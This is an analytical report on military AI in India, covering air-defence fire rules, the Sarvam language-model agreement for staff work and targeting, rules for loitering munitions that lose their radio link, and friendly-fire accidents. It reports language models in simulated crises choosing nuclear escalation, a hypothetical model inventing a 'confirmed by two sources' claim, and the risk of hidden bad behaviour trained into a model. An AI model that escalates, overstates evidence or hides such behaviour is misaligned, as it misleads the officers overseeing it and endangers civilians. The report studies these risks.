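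The commander can also set different rules for different weapons. Stimson Center's *Air Defense in South Asia* (2026) explains that air defences have several layers so that they can still succeed when one part fails. A missile battery that reaches 70 kilometres could wait for an officer's approval, because other weapons could still engage the target if the officer hesitates. The L-70 gun has an effective range of 4 kilometres, which a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour crosses in 96 seconds. Standing permission to fire makes more sense for the gun, and its short range limits the area in which it could hit the wrong aircraft.

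A cautious approach is to have a person approve every shot at first and relax the rule as experience grows. JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from a NATO-linked centre for air power research, treats a human in the loop as mandatory in testing, training and early use, with supervision by a human on the loop as a possible next stage. A war can upset that timetable. Akashteer went into combat 13 months after the first deliveries, with most of the 455 systems still undelivered, against raids that could leave no time to approve every shot.

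People can also decide which drones to ignore. If 40 of the 100 are heading for empty fields, ignoring them saves ammunition and gives the operator three seconds for each of the others instead of 1.8. But an officer has to decide in advance which places count as empty, and take the blame if a drone changes course.

Other countries may soon make these choices with the same equipment. In June 2026 India was discussing a possible sale of Akashteer to the United Arab Emirates, according to The Week's *What makes India’s Akashteer defence system an attractive option for the UAE?* (2026). Indian orders about who may allow free fire would not bind the buyer's officers, so India would have to write any limit it wanted to keep into the software or the sales contract.

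## Language models for staff work and targeting: the Sarvam agreement

Officers planning an operation usually have hours to decide, unlike the crew of an air-defence battery, but they have far more reports than they can read. They depend on people or software to pick out the important ones. India's joint staff now wants help from language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions and write. Its agreement with Sarvam, which the company announced on 27 October 2026, is a memorandum of understanding.

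### What the memorandum covers

Under the five-year memorandum, Sarvam will design, develop and deploy AI applications for operations, training and decision support, and provide technical support afterwards, according to IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026). The Army, Navy, Air Force and joint organisations would use the same language models, systems for interpreting maps and pictures, and software for running AI agents (programs that carry out several steps on their own). Lessons from a naval project could then help an army one, though the services would still have to agree to share their data.

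The announcement also lists target acquisition (finding, identifying and locating something to attack) and data fusion (merging reports from different sensors). The summary in Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) instead lists research, knowledge management, training and decision support. The two accounts may differ only in emphasis, but a program that proposes targets needs much stricter controls than one that finds a paragraph in a manual.

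Sarvam promises that people will keep oversight of "operational decisions". That clearly includes approving a strike, but it may not include concluding that a building is an enemy command post if the forces treat that as analysis, even though the conclusion puts the building on the target list.

Sarvam will do the work through Chanakya, a defence division it describes as "firewalled" from the rest of the business. According to Business Today's *Sarvam AI unveils ‘Chanakya’ vertical for critical, high-security AI needs*, Chanakya's software is meant for computers isolated from the internet and can analyse text and images and run multi-step tasks on its own. Its models will include Sarvam 105B, the company's largest.

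A memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties intend to do and leaves prices, quantities and delivery dates to later contracts. Published accounts of this one give no sum. Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026) calls it an "umbrella framework" and describes HQ IDS as "facilitating" the work, so the services will probably have to order and pay for each project. The most specific project it mentions is an "AI fabric" connecting elements of India's defence capabilities, but it does not name those elements. A job advertisement, Sarvam AI's *Engagement Principal, Chanakya*, seeks someone to turn AI capability into "funded, deployable programmes", which also suggests that the company still has to secure funding.

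A larger commitment may have been under discussion earlier in the year. In April, Sarvam and other Indian start-ups were in advanced talks with the defence ministry about a Rs 300 crore centre of excellence, according to an Economic Times report summarised in Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026). Its units would build systems trained on Indian data, including data on the country's terrain and climate. The systems would mostly process large volumes of surveillance and command data, a job that goes well beyond language models. The October accounts of the memorandum don't mention the centre. The ministry may have dropped it, delayed it or replaced it with the memorandum.

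### From a pile of reports to an officer's choice

The forces already have software that merges reports. Joshi describes Trinetra, an AI application that gives army commanders a single operational and intelligence picture, and another tool that collates electronic intelligence. A language model would let officers ask questions about such a picture in ordinary language, and would draft documents from it.

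Neither Sarvam nor HQ IDS has published a design, but systems of this kind usually start by retrieving relevant text. Software splits manuals, orders, patrol reports and intercepted messages into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Other programs turn drone pictures into text, such as "three lorries, one radio mast". When an officer asks a question, the software converts it into numbers too and fetches the passages that match most closely, perhaps 20 out of 50,000.

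The language model receives those 20 passages along with the question and writes a summary. If the officer asks for options, it drafts several "courses of action", the military term for alternative plans, with units, timings and risks for each. The officer picks one, changes one or rejects them all.

*Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) describes a small test of such a tool, which answered questions about a chapter of air-combat doctrine. Three pilots rated the answers it produced with each of three language models. Every pilot gave every model 3 out of 5 on a question about the weaknesses of Fighting Wing, a two-fighter formation, so the fault probably lay in the passages that the search supplied. On average, the pilots rated the relevance of the retrieved material at 3.67 and the clarity and terminology of the answers at 4.33.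 Three pilots are too few to prove much, but the gap is worrying because readers can't tell from a clear answer in correct military language that a paragraph is missing.

Suppose a staff asks where the enemy's brigade headquarters is. An intercepted message places it near a school, and a drone picture shows radio masts and parked vehicles there. Nine days earlier, a liaison officer reported that a relief agency had moved in with its own masts. But the officer called the place "the old college", so the report ranks 31st in the search results and the model never receives it.

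The summary names the school as the probable headquarters. One of the 20 passages is an analyst's note that only repeats the intercepted message, but the model counts it as independent evidence and writes "confirmed by two sources". It then drafts three options: a missile strike tonight, artillery fire at dawn, or a drone strike when more vehicles arrive.

The officer spends an hour on the decision, consults a lawyer, rejects artillery because of the houses nearby and chooses the missile as the most accurate. Each of these judgments is reasonable if the summary is right, and the log will show that a person made the decision. But the options don't include finding out who is in the school, and the invented confirmation makes checking seem unnecessary.

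Small losses at each step add up. If the search finds a crucial report nine times in ten, and the summary includes it nine times in ten, the report reaches the officer only 81 per cent of the time. A second officer approving the strike does not help if both read the same summary.

Showing the original passages next to each claim would expose the false confirmation, since both supposed sources come from one message. It would not reveal the missing report. To find that, someone has to search differently, for instance by pulling every report about the school's map coordinates, whatever the building is called. Automation bias makes people less likely to run that extra search.

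### How well models do staff work

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, in which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a plan. Military planners wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the models' briefs. Another model graded the briefs, and on a sample of its verdicts it agreed with the majority of four trained planners 78 per cent of the time.

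The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. On average, models met 58 per cent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 per cent when they had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when they had to infer something that no document stated. About six in ten failures were omissions. For example, Claude Opus 5 was given a table naming seven partner governments and cited it three times in its brief, but wrote only "willing regional partners". A reader would see nothing wrong with that phrase but would not learn which countries had agreed to help.

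Each brief also contained three to five errors from a list the planners had drawn up beforehand, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Letting the models reason for longer made little difference. They did worst at identifying what the commander still needs to know before deciding, meeting only 31 per cent of the requirements. In the school example, a good staff would have done this by asking who was in the building.

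Human staff might also miss a lot, but the test has no human baseline because a planning team takes a week or more to write a brief. The test also follows American planning doctrine, and Sarvam's model was not among the 20 tested.

AI has outpaced people at a narrower planning job. In the second of the US Air Force's DASH experiments, software drew up ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human team drew up three in 16 minutes, according to TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that not all of the software's plans would have worked, and that the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

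The third experiment went better. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the plans from the best of several tools were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans that people made in about 19 minutes. The evaluators saw no hallucinations (invented details), according to Breaking Defense (2026). However, the tools may not have been language models.

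Much of the difference comes from the tasks. The Air Force tools had to fit aircraft, fuel, routes and timings together, and a planner can check a plan against those limits. In MA-Bench, models had to decide what mattered in a set of partly contradictory documents. Similar software from Sarvam would therefore deserve more trust for matching aircraft to missions than for assessing a situation for a commander. Given the human teams' 48 per cent, however, an officer's own hurried plan may not be safer.

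### Advice in a crisis

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, so a planning tool that favours escalation could do great harm even if it never controls a weapon. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from a list of actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

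In 95 per cent of the games both sides made nuclear threats or sent other nuclear signals, and no model chose any of the eight listed concessions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A model that seems cautious without a deadline may therefore give very different advice when an officer sets one. But the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may explain part of the change. The models also acted as national leaders, with no officers to overrule them.

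The language of a question can also affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports tests of models on the same scenarios in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs of each. In a scenario labelled "balanced", Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched nuclear weapons in 93 per cent of the English runs but 17 per cent of the Japanese ones. GPT-5.2 and several other models launched in nearly every run in any language. Sarvam promotes its model as capable in 22 Indian languages, so the forces should check whether a question in Hindi or Tamil gets the same advice as one in English.

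Other studies are more reassuring. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models given geopolitical scenarios chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that users could strongly influence how escalatory a model's advice was by rewording their instructions or changing the model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are.

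The results differ so much partly because the models and scenarios differ, so any single escalation rate is a poor guide to Sarvam's tools. Users can make a model more cautious, but they could also make it less cautious by accident, for instance by rewriting its instructions to get shorter answers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which models made different decisions when researchers reworded a crisis or ran it again. Staff can check for this quickly by asking the same question five times in different words. An officer should not rely on any of the answers if they conflict, and even answers that agree could all be wrong because the model lacked the same report each time.

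### The case for an Indian model

Secrecy is the simplest argument for a domestic model. Officers who send war plans to a foreign company's servers have to trust that company, its staff and its government. Chanakya's isolated computers would remove the need for that trust.

A foreign supplier could also cut India off or refuse certain work. Business Today's article on the proposed centre mentions the dispute between the American company Anthropic and the Pentagon, in which Anthropic objected to the use of its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. India would have less influence over an American company than the Pentagon does. A refusal might look to a staff officer as it did in MA-Bench, where a content filter stopped Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 mid-sentence, without explanation, in every brief on one crisis and four out of five on another.

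But both arguments support running a model on India's own computers, which doesn't require training it in India. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the trained model, so anyone can download it and run it offline, where nobody abroad can switch it off. The best open-weight model in MA-Bench, the Chinese GLM-5.3, scored 0.505 on a scale where a perfect brief gets 1, almost level with Claude Opus 5 at 0.514.

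India would have good reason not to trust a Chinese model with war plans, even on Indian machines, because a developer can train a model to behave badly in rare situations that tests may miss. According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company trained both models from scratch in India on data it selected itself. Their Indian origin is an advantage because Indian officials can ask the developer what went into them and put more legal pressure on it than on a company in Beijing or San Francisco.

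However, Sarvam is not fully independent of foreign technology. It compressed one version of the 105B model with software from the American chip company NVIDIA, according to its description of that version. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam and C-DAC come together to build India’s sovereign AI stack* announces a plan to add Indian computing hardware, but the agreement is another memorandum of understanding.

None of this shows that the model gives good answers. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave the larger model 18 points on an index that averages several general tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 51 when the testing company revised the index, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* claims that the model matches or beats most leading models "of its class". The score and the claim could both be true if the class consists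 of models that need similarly little computing power. For each piece of text, Sarvam 105B uses only about a tenth of its 106 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), which would help on a headquarters' limited hardware. Neither the index nor the company's claim covers military planning.

Sarvam has also replaced the model behind the 105B name with a newer version, so the April score may be out of date. Customers did not have to change anything. This is convenient for businesses, but it creates a risk that officers in a headquarters might not notice that the model they had learned to work with had changed. The forces could keep the old version on their isolated computers until the new one has passed the same trustworthiness tests.

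An opinion article in ETV Bharat argues that India needs battle-management systems "designed, trained, and tested on Indian doctrine". Testing would settle whether such systems are reliable. Indian planners could write their own version of MA-Bench, with mountain and maritime crises, reports in several languages and a few crucial documents that are hard to find. They could then compare staffs using Sarvam's model, a foreign open-weight model and no AI. If each brief takes a team a week, testing three kinds of staff on ten crises would take 30 team-weeks, little effort next to a five-year programme.

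The testers should be independent of the officials who promote the purchase. The government was set to take a stake of 1 to 2 per cent in Sarvam in return for subsidised computing power, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The stake would be worth only $15 million to $30 million at the company's $1.5 billion valuation, but it would make the state a part-owner, as well as a supporter and customer, of a company whose product its officers must be free to reject.

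## Attack drones: what happens when the radio link is lost

An officer can reject a language model's plan at any point before giving the order, but the operator of an attack drone may be unable to stop it after launch. The order to stop has to reach the drone by radio, and the enemy will try to block the signal. India's government has approved three purchases of such drones in principle since December 2025.

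### What the government has approved

The Defence Acquisition Council, the ministry's highest body for purchases, gave the latest approval on 26 October 2026, accepting proposals worth about Rs 2.12 lakh crore (2.12 trillion rupees). According to *Kamikaze drones, more K9 Vajras* (Rana, 2026), six of the Army's ten items are drones, counter-drone equipment or air defence. One is a "long-range kamikaze drone system", the ministry's term for long-range loitering munitions.

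On 3 July the council had accepted proposals worth about Rs 52,000 crore, including one for a jet-powered loitering munition. The ministry expects this drone to provide "enhanced electronic warfare capability" as well as greater lethality and survivability, according to IANS's *Centre clears Rs 52,000 crore procurement to boost armed forces' capabilities* (2026). The phrase might mean that the drone can jam enemy radios, or that it can keep working when its own radio link is jammed.

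Both decisions are Acceptances of Necessity, the government's approval in principle to start a purchase, and not contracts. Companies still have to bid, and the ministry has to evaluate their products and negotiate prices, as Rana (2026) explains in *First DAC under new military leadership clears Rs 52,000 crore buys*. The most expensive purchases also need approval from the Cabinet Committee on Security. The October total also covers guns, helicopters and naval equipment, so it doesn't show how much will be spent on drones.

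The council had already accepted loitering munitions for the artillery on 29 December 2025, for precision strikes on tactical targets, according to the defence magazine Force. Swarm drones, which coordinate with one another, were among the proposals it accepted in July 2022 (India Strategic's *Defence Acquisition Council, headed by Defence Minister Rajnath Singh, approves arms procurement*). The Army is also forming units to use such weapons. Open Magazine's *Drones, Missiles and Air Defence* (2026) reports that the Defence Minister told members of Parliament in November 2026 about the Army's new Ashni drone platoons, Bhairav battalions and Shaktibaan regiments, which specialise in drone operations, rapid response and precision strikes.

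### How jamming moves the decision on board

A crew launches a loitering munition towards a search area. It usually flies there on its own, circles, and sends back video. The operator or a program spots a possible target in the video, and a person or a program then decides whether to strike. With many types, the operator can still call off the attack during the dive. A person's decision to strike and the ability to abort both depend on a radio link that carries video one way and commands the other. A jammer drowns out the commands by transmitting noise on the same frequency. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is 40 kilometres from the munition, the jammer is 2 kilometres from it, and both transmit with equal power, the noise arrives (40 ÷ 2)², or 400, times as strong as the command.

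The munition gets closer to the enemy's jammers as it nears the target, so the link is most likely to fail when the operator most needs it. In mountains, a ridge can also block the signal once the munition dives behind it, even without jamming.

An operator who loses the radio link to a munition can neither approve a strike nor stop one. The munition's behaviour then depends on settings that people chose before launch. It may therefore have no human in the loop during its last minute, even if it had one for the previous hour.

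Armies can try to keep the link working. Russia's attack drones carry radios that form a mesh network, in which each drone passes on signals for the others, according to *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026). A fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone is immune to radio jamming, but its length limits the range. A working link does not by itself protect civilians. Moroziuk mentions that human pilots have used small camera drones to stalk Ukrainian civilians on their way to work.

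Commanders may also prefer drones with no radio link, since transmissions can reveal a drone's position. Zakharchenko (2026) reports in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that Russia's AI-enabled Molniya drones may escape early warning from conventional drone detectors. A rule that covers only munitions that lose their link would not apply to those launched without one.

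### Three rules for the same road

Suppose an Indian battery has 20 munitions near a road that both enemy army lorries and civilians use. Jamming cuts the radio link to 14 of the munitions. Operators had already marked a particular lorry on the screen for eight of these, while the other six were still searching.

Under the strictest rule, a munition aborts when it loses its link. It flies back to where the link worked, or crashes in an empty place that the crew chose beforehand, ideally with its warhead disarmed. Only the six munitions still in contact can attack, so people keep full control over strikes.

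The military disadvantage is large, since one good jammer could protect the whole road. The battery would need about 47 munitions to get 14 attacks through the same jamming.

A looser rule lets a munition strike only a target that a person approved before the link failed. The software follows the marked lorry and steers into it, and the munition aborts if it loses sight of the lorry. The eight munitions with marked targets can now attack too, bringing the total to 14. This rule prevents even fewer attacks on bridges or fuel depots, because an operator can approve a fixed target before launch.

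A person has judged each target, but once the link is lost, they cannot react if a bus stops next to the lorry. A munition that loses contact 3 kilometres from its target takes 72 seconds to arrive at 150 kilometres an hour. It takes 18 seconds at 600 kilometres an hour, the top speed that *800 Russian jet-powered drones launched over 4 days* (Basmat, 2026) gives for Russian jet-powered drones. A jet-powered drone therefore leaves less time for the scene to change after contact is lost, but it also gives the operator less time to look beforehand.

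If the link fails 30 kilometres from the target, the slow munition flies unsupervised for 12 minutes and the jet for three. An approval that expires after two minutes would allow both to attack from 3 kilometres but neither from 30.

The loosest of the three rules lets a munition strike anything that matches a class, such as "army lorry", within a set area and time. All 20 munitions can attack, including those that had found nothing when the link failed. People still choose the class, area and time, but the 14 cut-off munitions select their own targets, which makes them autonomous weapons.

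The danger depends as much on the traffic as on the software. Suppose 20 army lorries and 400 civilian vehicles use the road during the approved period, and the program recognises 90 per cent of the army lorries but mistakes 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles for them. It would label 18 army lorries and eight civilian vehicles as army lorries, so almost a third of the vehicles with that label would be civilian. On a military track with the same 20 lorries but only ten civilian vehicles, the share would be about 1 per cent.

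The table applies these figures to the busy road. It assumes that operators make no mistakes and that every munition finds something to attack if its rule allows it.

| Rule | Munitions that attack | Attacks on targets chosen by software | Civilian vehicles among those targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort on loss of link | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Strike only an approved target | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Strike anything of a set class | 20 | 14 | about 4 |

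On this road, the approved-target rule looks like the best compromise. Switching to the class rule adds six attacks but results in about four strikes on civilian vehicles. The class rule is easier to justify when the targets are warships far from shipping lanes, or tanks in an area that civilians have left.

Limits on where a munition may attack work only if it can determine its position. An enemy who jams the operator's link will often jam satellite navigation too, and a munition that has drifted 5 kilometres may mistake the wrong road for the approved one. It could correct its position by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, or abort when its position becomes too uncertain. A time limit is more robust because the munition needs only a clock to follow it.

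Swarms make the class rule more tempting even without jamming, because one operator may not have time to mark a target for every drone.

### What Ukraine's experience adds

Ukraine and Russia already use something close to the approved-target rule. Until recently, both used machine vision on a large scale only to follow a target in the last stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen it, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. For example, once an operator has pointed Ukraine's Bumblebee drone at a target, the drone can still hit it after heavy jamming cuts off the pilot (Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*). So the rule is practical in combat, but this doesn't show how often the software follows the wrong vehicle.

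Some drones now choose the target as well. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had sent it towards a petrol station, where its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, was to pick the exact target. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

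The claim that nobody was controlling the drone comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, but the physical evidence is fairly strong. Meduza reports that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. It also reports that the Molniya drones investigators examined had cameras and small computers but no antennas to link them to an operator. The code is more important evidence, because a drone without an antenna might just fly to fixed coordinates. The experts said the code contained the kinds of object the drone should attack.

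The fatal error in this case seems to have been in steering, not recognition. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times that the drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station. A perfect list of permitted targets would not have prevented that. With a working radio link, a pilot might have steered round the building or called off the attack, although human pilots crash too. Tests of these weapons should measure where they explode when they miss, and not only how well they tell a lorry from a bus.

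The Insider reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, an American think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. It was probably not the first time a drone killed people without a human in the loop, as a Ukrainian developer said in 2026 that AI-controlled drones had killed Russian soldiers in a 2024 test (QOSHE's *Ukraine’s Drones Can Now Kill Without a Human in the Loop* (2026)). CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Russia's V2U drones also lack the parts needed for operator control, and appear to coordinate in groups by recognising markings on one another. Jamming radio signals would not disrupt this coordination.

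The attacks on Kyiv in December 2026 show the danger of a poor rule for what drones do when jammed. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that the standard program makes a jammed drone keep searching for a target while it has fuel, and that another makes it strike anywhere (vlasti.net's summary of a Financial Times report). When only fuel limits the search, a jet-powered drone with ten minutes' fuel left could attack something 100 kilometres from where it lost contact.

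It is hard to confirm such programming from the damage alone, because a hole in a roof looks the same whether the drone chose the roof, was aimed at it or lost its way. The number of drones is clearer. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) cites an analyst who says Russia sent roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. It also reports that drones with autonomous guidance took part in the attack on 2 December. It is unclear how many of them selected their own targets.

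Ukraine's commander-in-chief says its forces now shoot down 80 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones, Fenbert (2026) reports in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. Losses on that scale increase the pressure against an abort rule. If India launched 100 munitions against such defences, 20 would survive. If jamming then cut off 14 of those, as in the road example, an abort rule would leave only six to attack.

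Jamming also becomes a less reliable defence. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) quotes Beskrestnov as saying that electronic warfare could neither bring down nor redirect the drones over Kyiv. India's council accepted Akash Tarang, a system for jamming hostile drones, at the same July meeting as the jet-powered munition. It should still work well against drones that need a pilot. But jamming a drone that attacks anything it can find could move the explosion from a military target to a block of flats, so crews near a city would need guns or missiles ready as well.

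### The rule India has yet to publish

India does not appear to have published any of the three rules. The October announcement, carried in Bilkul Online's *DAC Approves Defence Acquisition Proposals Worth Rs 2.12 Lakh Crore* (2026), describes the Army's new drones as improving surveillance and targeting but does not mention human control or lost links. The forces may have a secret rule, or the ministry may plan to settle the matter with the manufacturers.

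India has good reasons to keep some details secret. For example, an enemy who knew that approvals expired after two minutes would try to jam munitions a little more than two minutes from their targets. But India could publish a general principle, such as never striking a moving target that no person has approved, without revealing the expiry time. An enemy would probably work out an abort rule anyway after watching a few jammed munitions turn back.

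Cost is unlikely to be the deciding factor. Kryzhanivska reports that some Russian systems run on computers that cost about $100. At that price, the Rs 400 crore reportedly planned for automation each year would buy about 420,000 of them. A cheap part or a software update could turn an ordinary munition into an autonomous weapon.

The July and October approvals come before the contracts, so the ministry can still put the rule, including how long an approval lasts, into its requirements. During trials, testers could cut the link at different distances, move a bus next to the target and see what the munition does.

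About 82 per cent of the October purchases are due to come from Indian industry, which should make it easier to inspect the code. Ukrainian investigators could read the Molniya's list of targets because its computer was unencrypted. India would want to encrypt the computers in its own munitions so that an enemy could not read the target list from a wreck, but its inspectors should be able to read it before launch.

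## Does a person in the chain prevent mistakes? Accidents and experiments

General Subramani's call for human involvement is based on the assumption that people will stop a weapon when something goes wrong. In three accidents, one American and two Indian, people could have prevented a launch and did not. In the American accident, crews trusted a computer. Computers played little part in the mistakes that led to the two Indian launches.

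### The Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its computer classifies the objects on its radar and shows them to the crew as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. It also sends aircraft a coded radio challenge (IFF, or "identification friend or foe"). During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries had orders to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

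On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning from a mission when its IFF transponder failed and a Patriot missile system misidentified it. *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (The Times, 2004) reports that the Patriot's crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether it was a friendly bomber or an Iraqi missile. They fired, killing both airmen. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the Patriot's crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement.

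Patriots also shot down a US fighter, killing its pilot. In another incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response (Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*).

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, investigated all three incidents. It could not establish every cause, but it found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Data links between air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software.

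That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the software misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. It would classify 99.99 per cent of those flights correctly, but it would also raise about four false alarms alongside nine correct ones, so almost a third of its warnings would be wrong. In the actual record, two of the 11 Patriot engagements the board describes were against friendly aircraft.

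The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. Friendly fire has since destroyed three American F-15s in Kuwait. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* leaves open whether a Patriot battery or a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, so the loss is not yet evidence for or against automation.

### The helicopter at Budgam, 2019

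On 27 February 2019, the day after India bombed Balakot in Pakistan, the two countries' fighter jets were fighting about 100 kilometres from the Srinagar air base. An Indian Mi-17 helicopter had taken off from the base with its identification friend-or-foe (IFF) transponder switched off, and air traffic control called it back. At 10:10 the base's chief operations officer assigned an approaching object, 23 kilometres away, to a missile unit. At 10:14 an Israeli-made Spyder missile brought down the helicopter at Budgam, killing six airmen and a civilian on the ground.

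These times come from the findings of a court martial in April 2023, which Thakur reports in *Group Capt dismissed for attack on own copter, day after Balakot strike*. The court found the operations officer guilty on five of nine charges, including letting the helicopter fly without IFF and failing to keep track of it. It ordered the officer's dismissal, but the head of the air force had to confirm the sentence, and a High Court had barred the findings from taking effect while it considered the officer's case.

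The officer and the base's senior air traffic controller had also challenged the original inquiry, partly because it had no technical member from air traffic control (Delhi High Court, *Group Captain Suman Roy Chowdhury vs Union Of India And Ors*, 2020). The Armed Forces Tribunal later upheld the inquiry, according to Mohan's *AFT upholds court of inquiry into Srinagar chopper fratricide case of 2019*.

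Air traffic controllers at the base had information that could have saved the helicopter. They were in contact with it and knew it was returning, while the weapon operators took it for an unmanned aircraft, according to sources in ThePrint's *IAF probe confirms 27 February Budgam chopper crash*. The air force's command network, IACCS, had not marked it "Red", the label for enemy aircraft, so excessive trust in a computer is a poor explanation for the decision to fire.

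The silent transponder did matter. During an alert, air-defence units may engage any aircraft that neither identifies itself by IFF nor stays in airspace reserved for friendly aircraft, according to an official quoted in DefenseMirror's *IAF Mi-17 Chopper Downed by Friendly Fire During India-Pak Aerial Engagement*. But crews at Srinagar routinely switched their transponders off, despite a 2017 order to keep them on, because the signals interfered with civilian transmissions and could reveal an aircraft to the enemy. The rule therefore made normal practice for friendly aircraft at that base a reason to shoot. More accurate software would not have fixed this, but a call to the control tower probably would have.

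### The BrahMos launch, 2022

At about 7 pm on 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile took off by accident during maintenance and inspection. It flew about 200 kilometres from Sirsa, in northern India, and crashed near Mian Channu in Pakistan, according to Kadidal and Gairola in *Technical fault causes Indian missile to crash in Pakistan*. The missile was unarmed and hurt nobody. Pakistan did not fire back, Kimball notes in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, but the accident raised concern because both countries have nuclear weapons.

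Two days later the defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" (DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022)). By August, an air force inquiry had instead found that three officers departed from standard procedure, and the air force had dismissed them, Kadidal (2022) reported.

The air force later told the Delhi High Court that crews had left the missiles' combat connectors plugged into a junction box, and that the convoy commander had not made sure the crews unplugged them before the launcher moved by road (The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*). Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani institute, quotes a finding that the combat crew knew the connectors were attached but did not stop the launcher's commander from committing the unsafe act that fired the missile.

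Several people could therefore have prevented the launch. The vehicle is called a "mobile autonomous launcher", but the inquiry blamed people, not software. Its findings call for some caution because the air force was investigating itself and one of the dismissed officers has disputed the blame in court. If the findings are right, adding another person to the crew might not have helped, since the people already there knew about the danger. A lock that made firing impossible during a road move would not have depended on anyone speaking up.

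### What experiments show about automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice, as the Tornado's case suggests, or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. People can make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's correct output, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Shaw, the ship's computer correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack.

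Accidents cannot show how common either mistake is, because nobody investigates the cases an operator gets right. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn therefore tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds for each of ten pictures, some partly hidden.

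In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. Participants received no advice in the control rounds.

People with very little experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more were the most likely to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make officers worse at supervising AI if it gives them confidence without teaching them how the system fails.

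In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier study who were also about 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed that advice in switching to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the public. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

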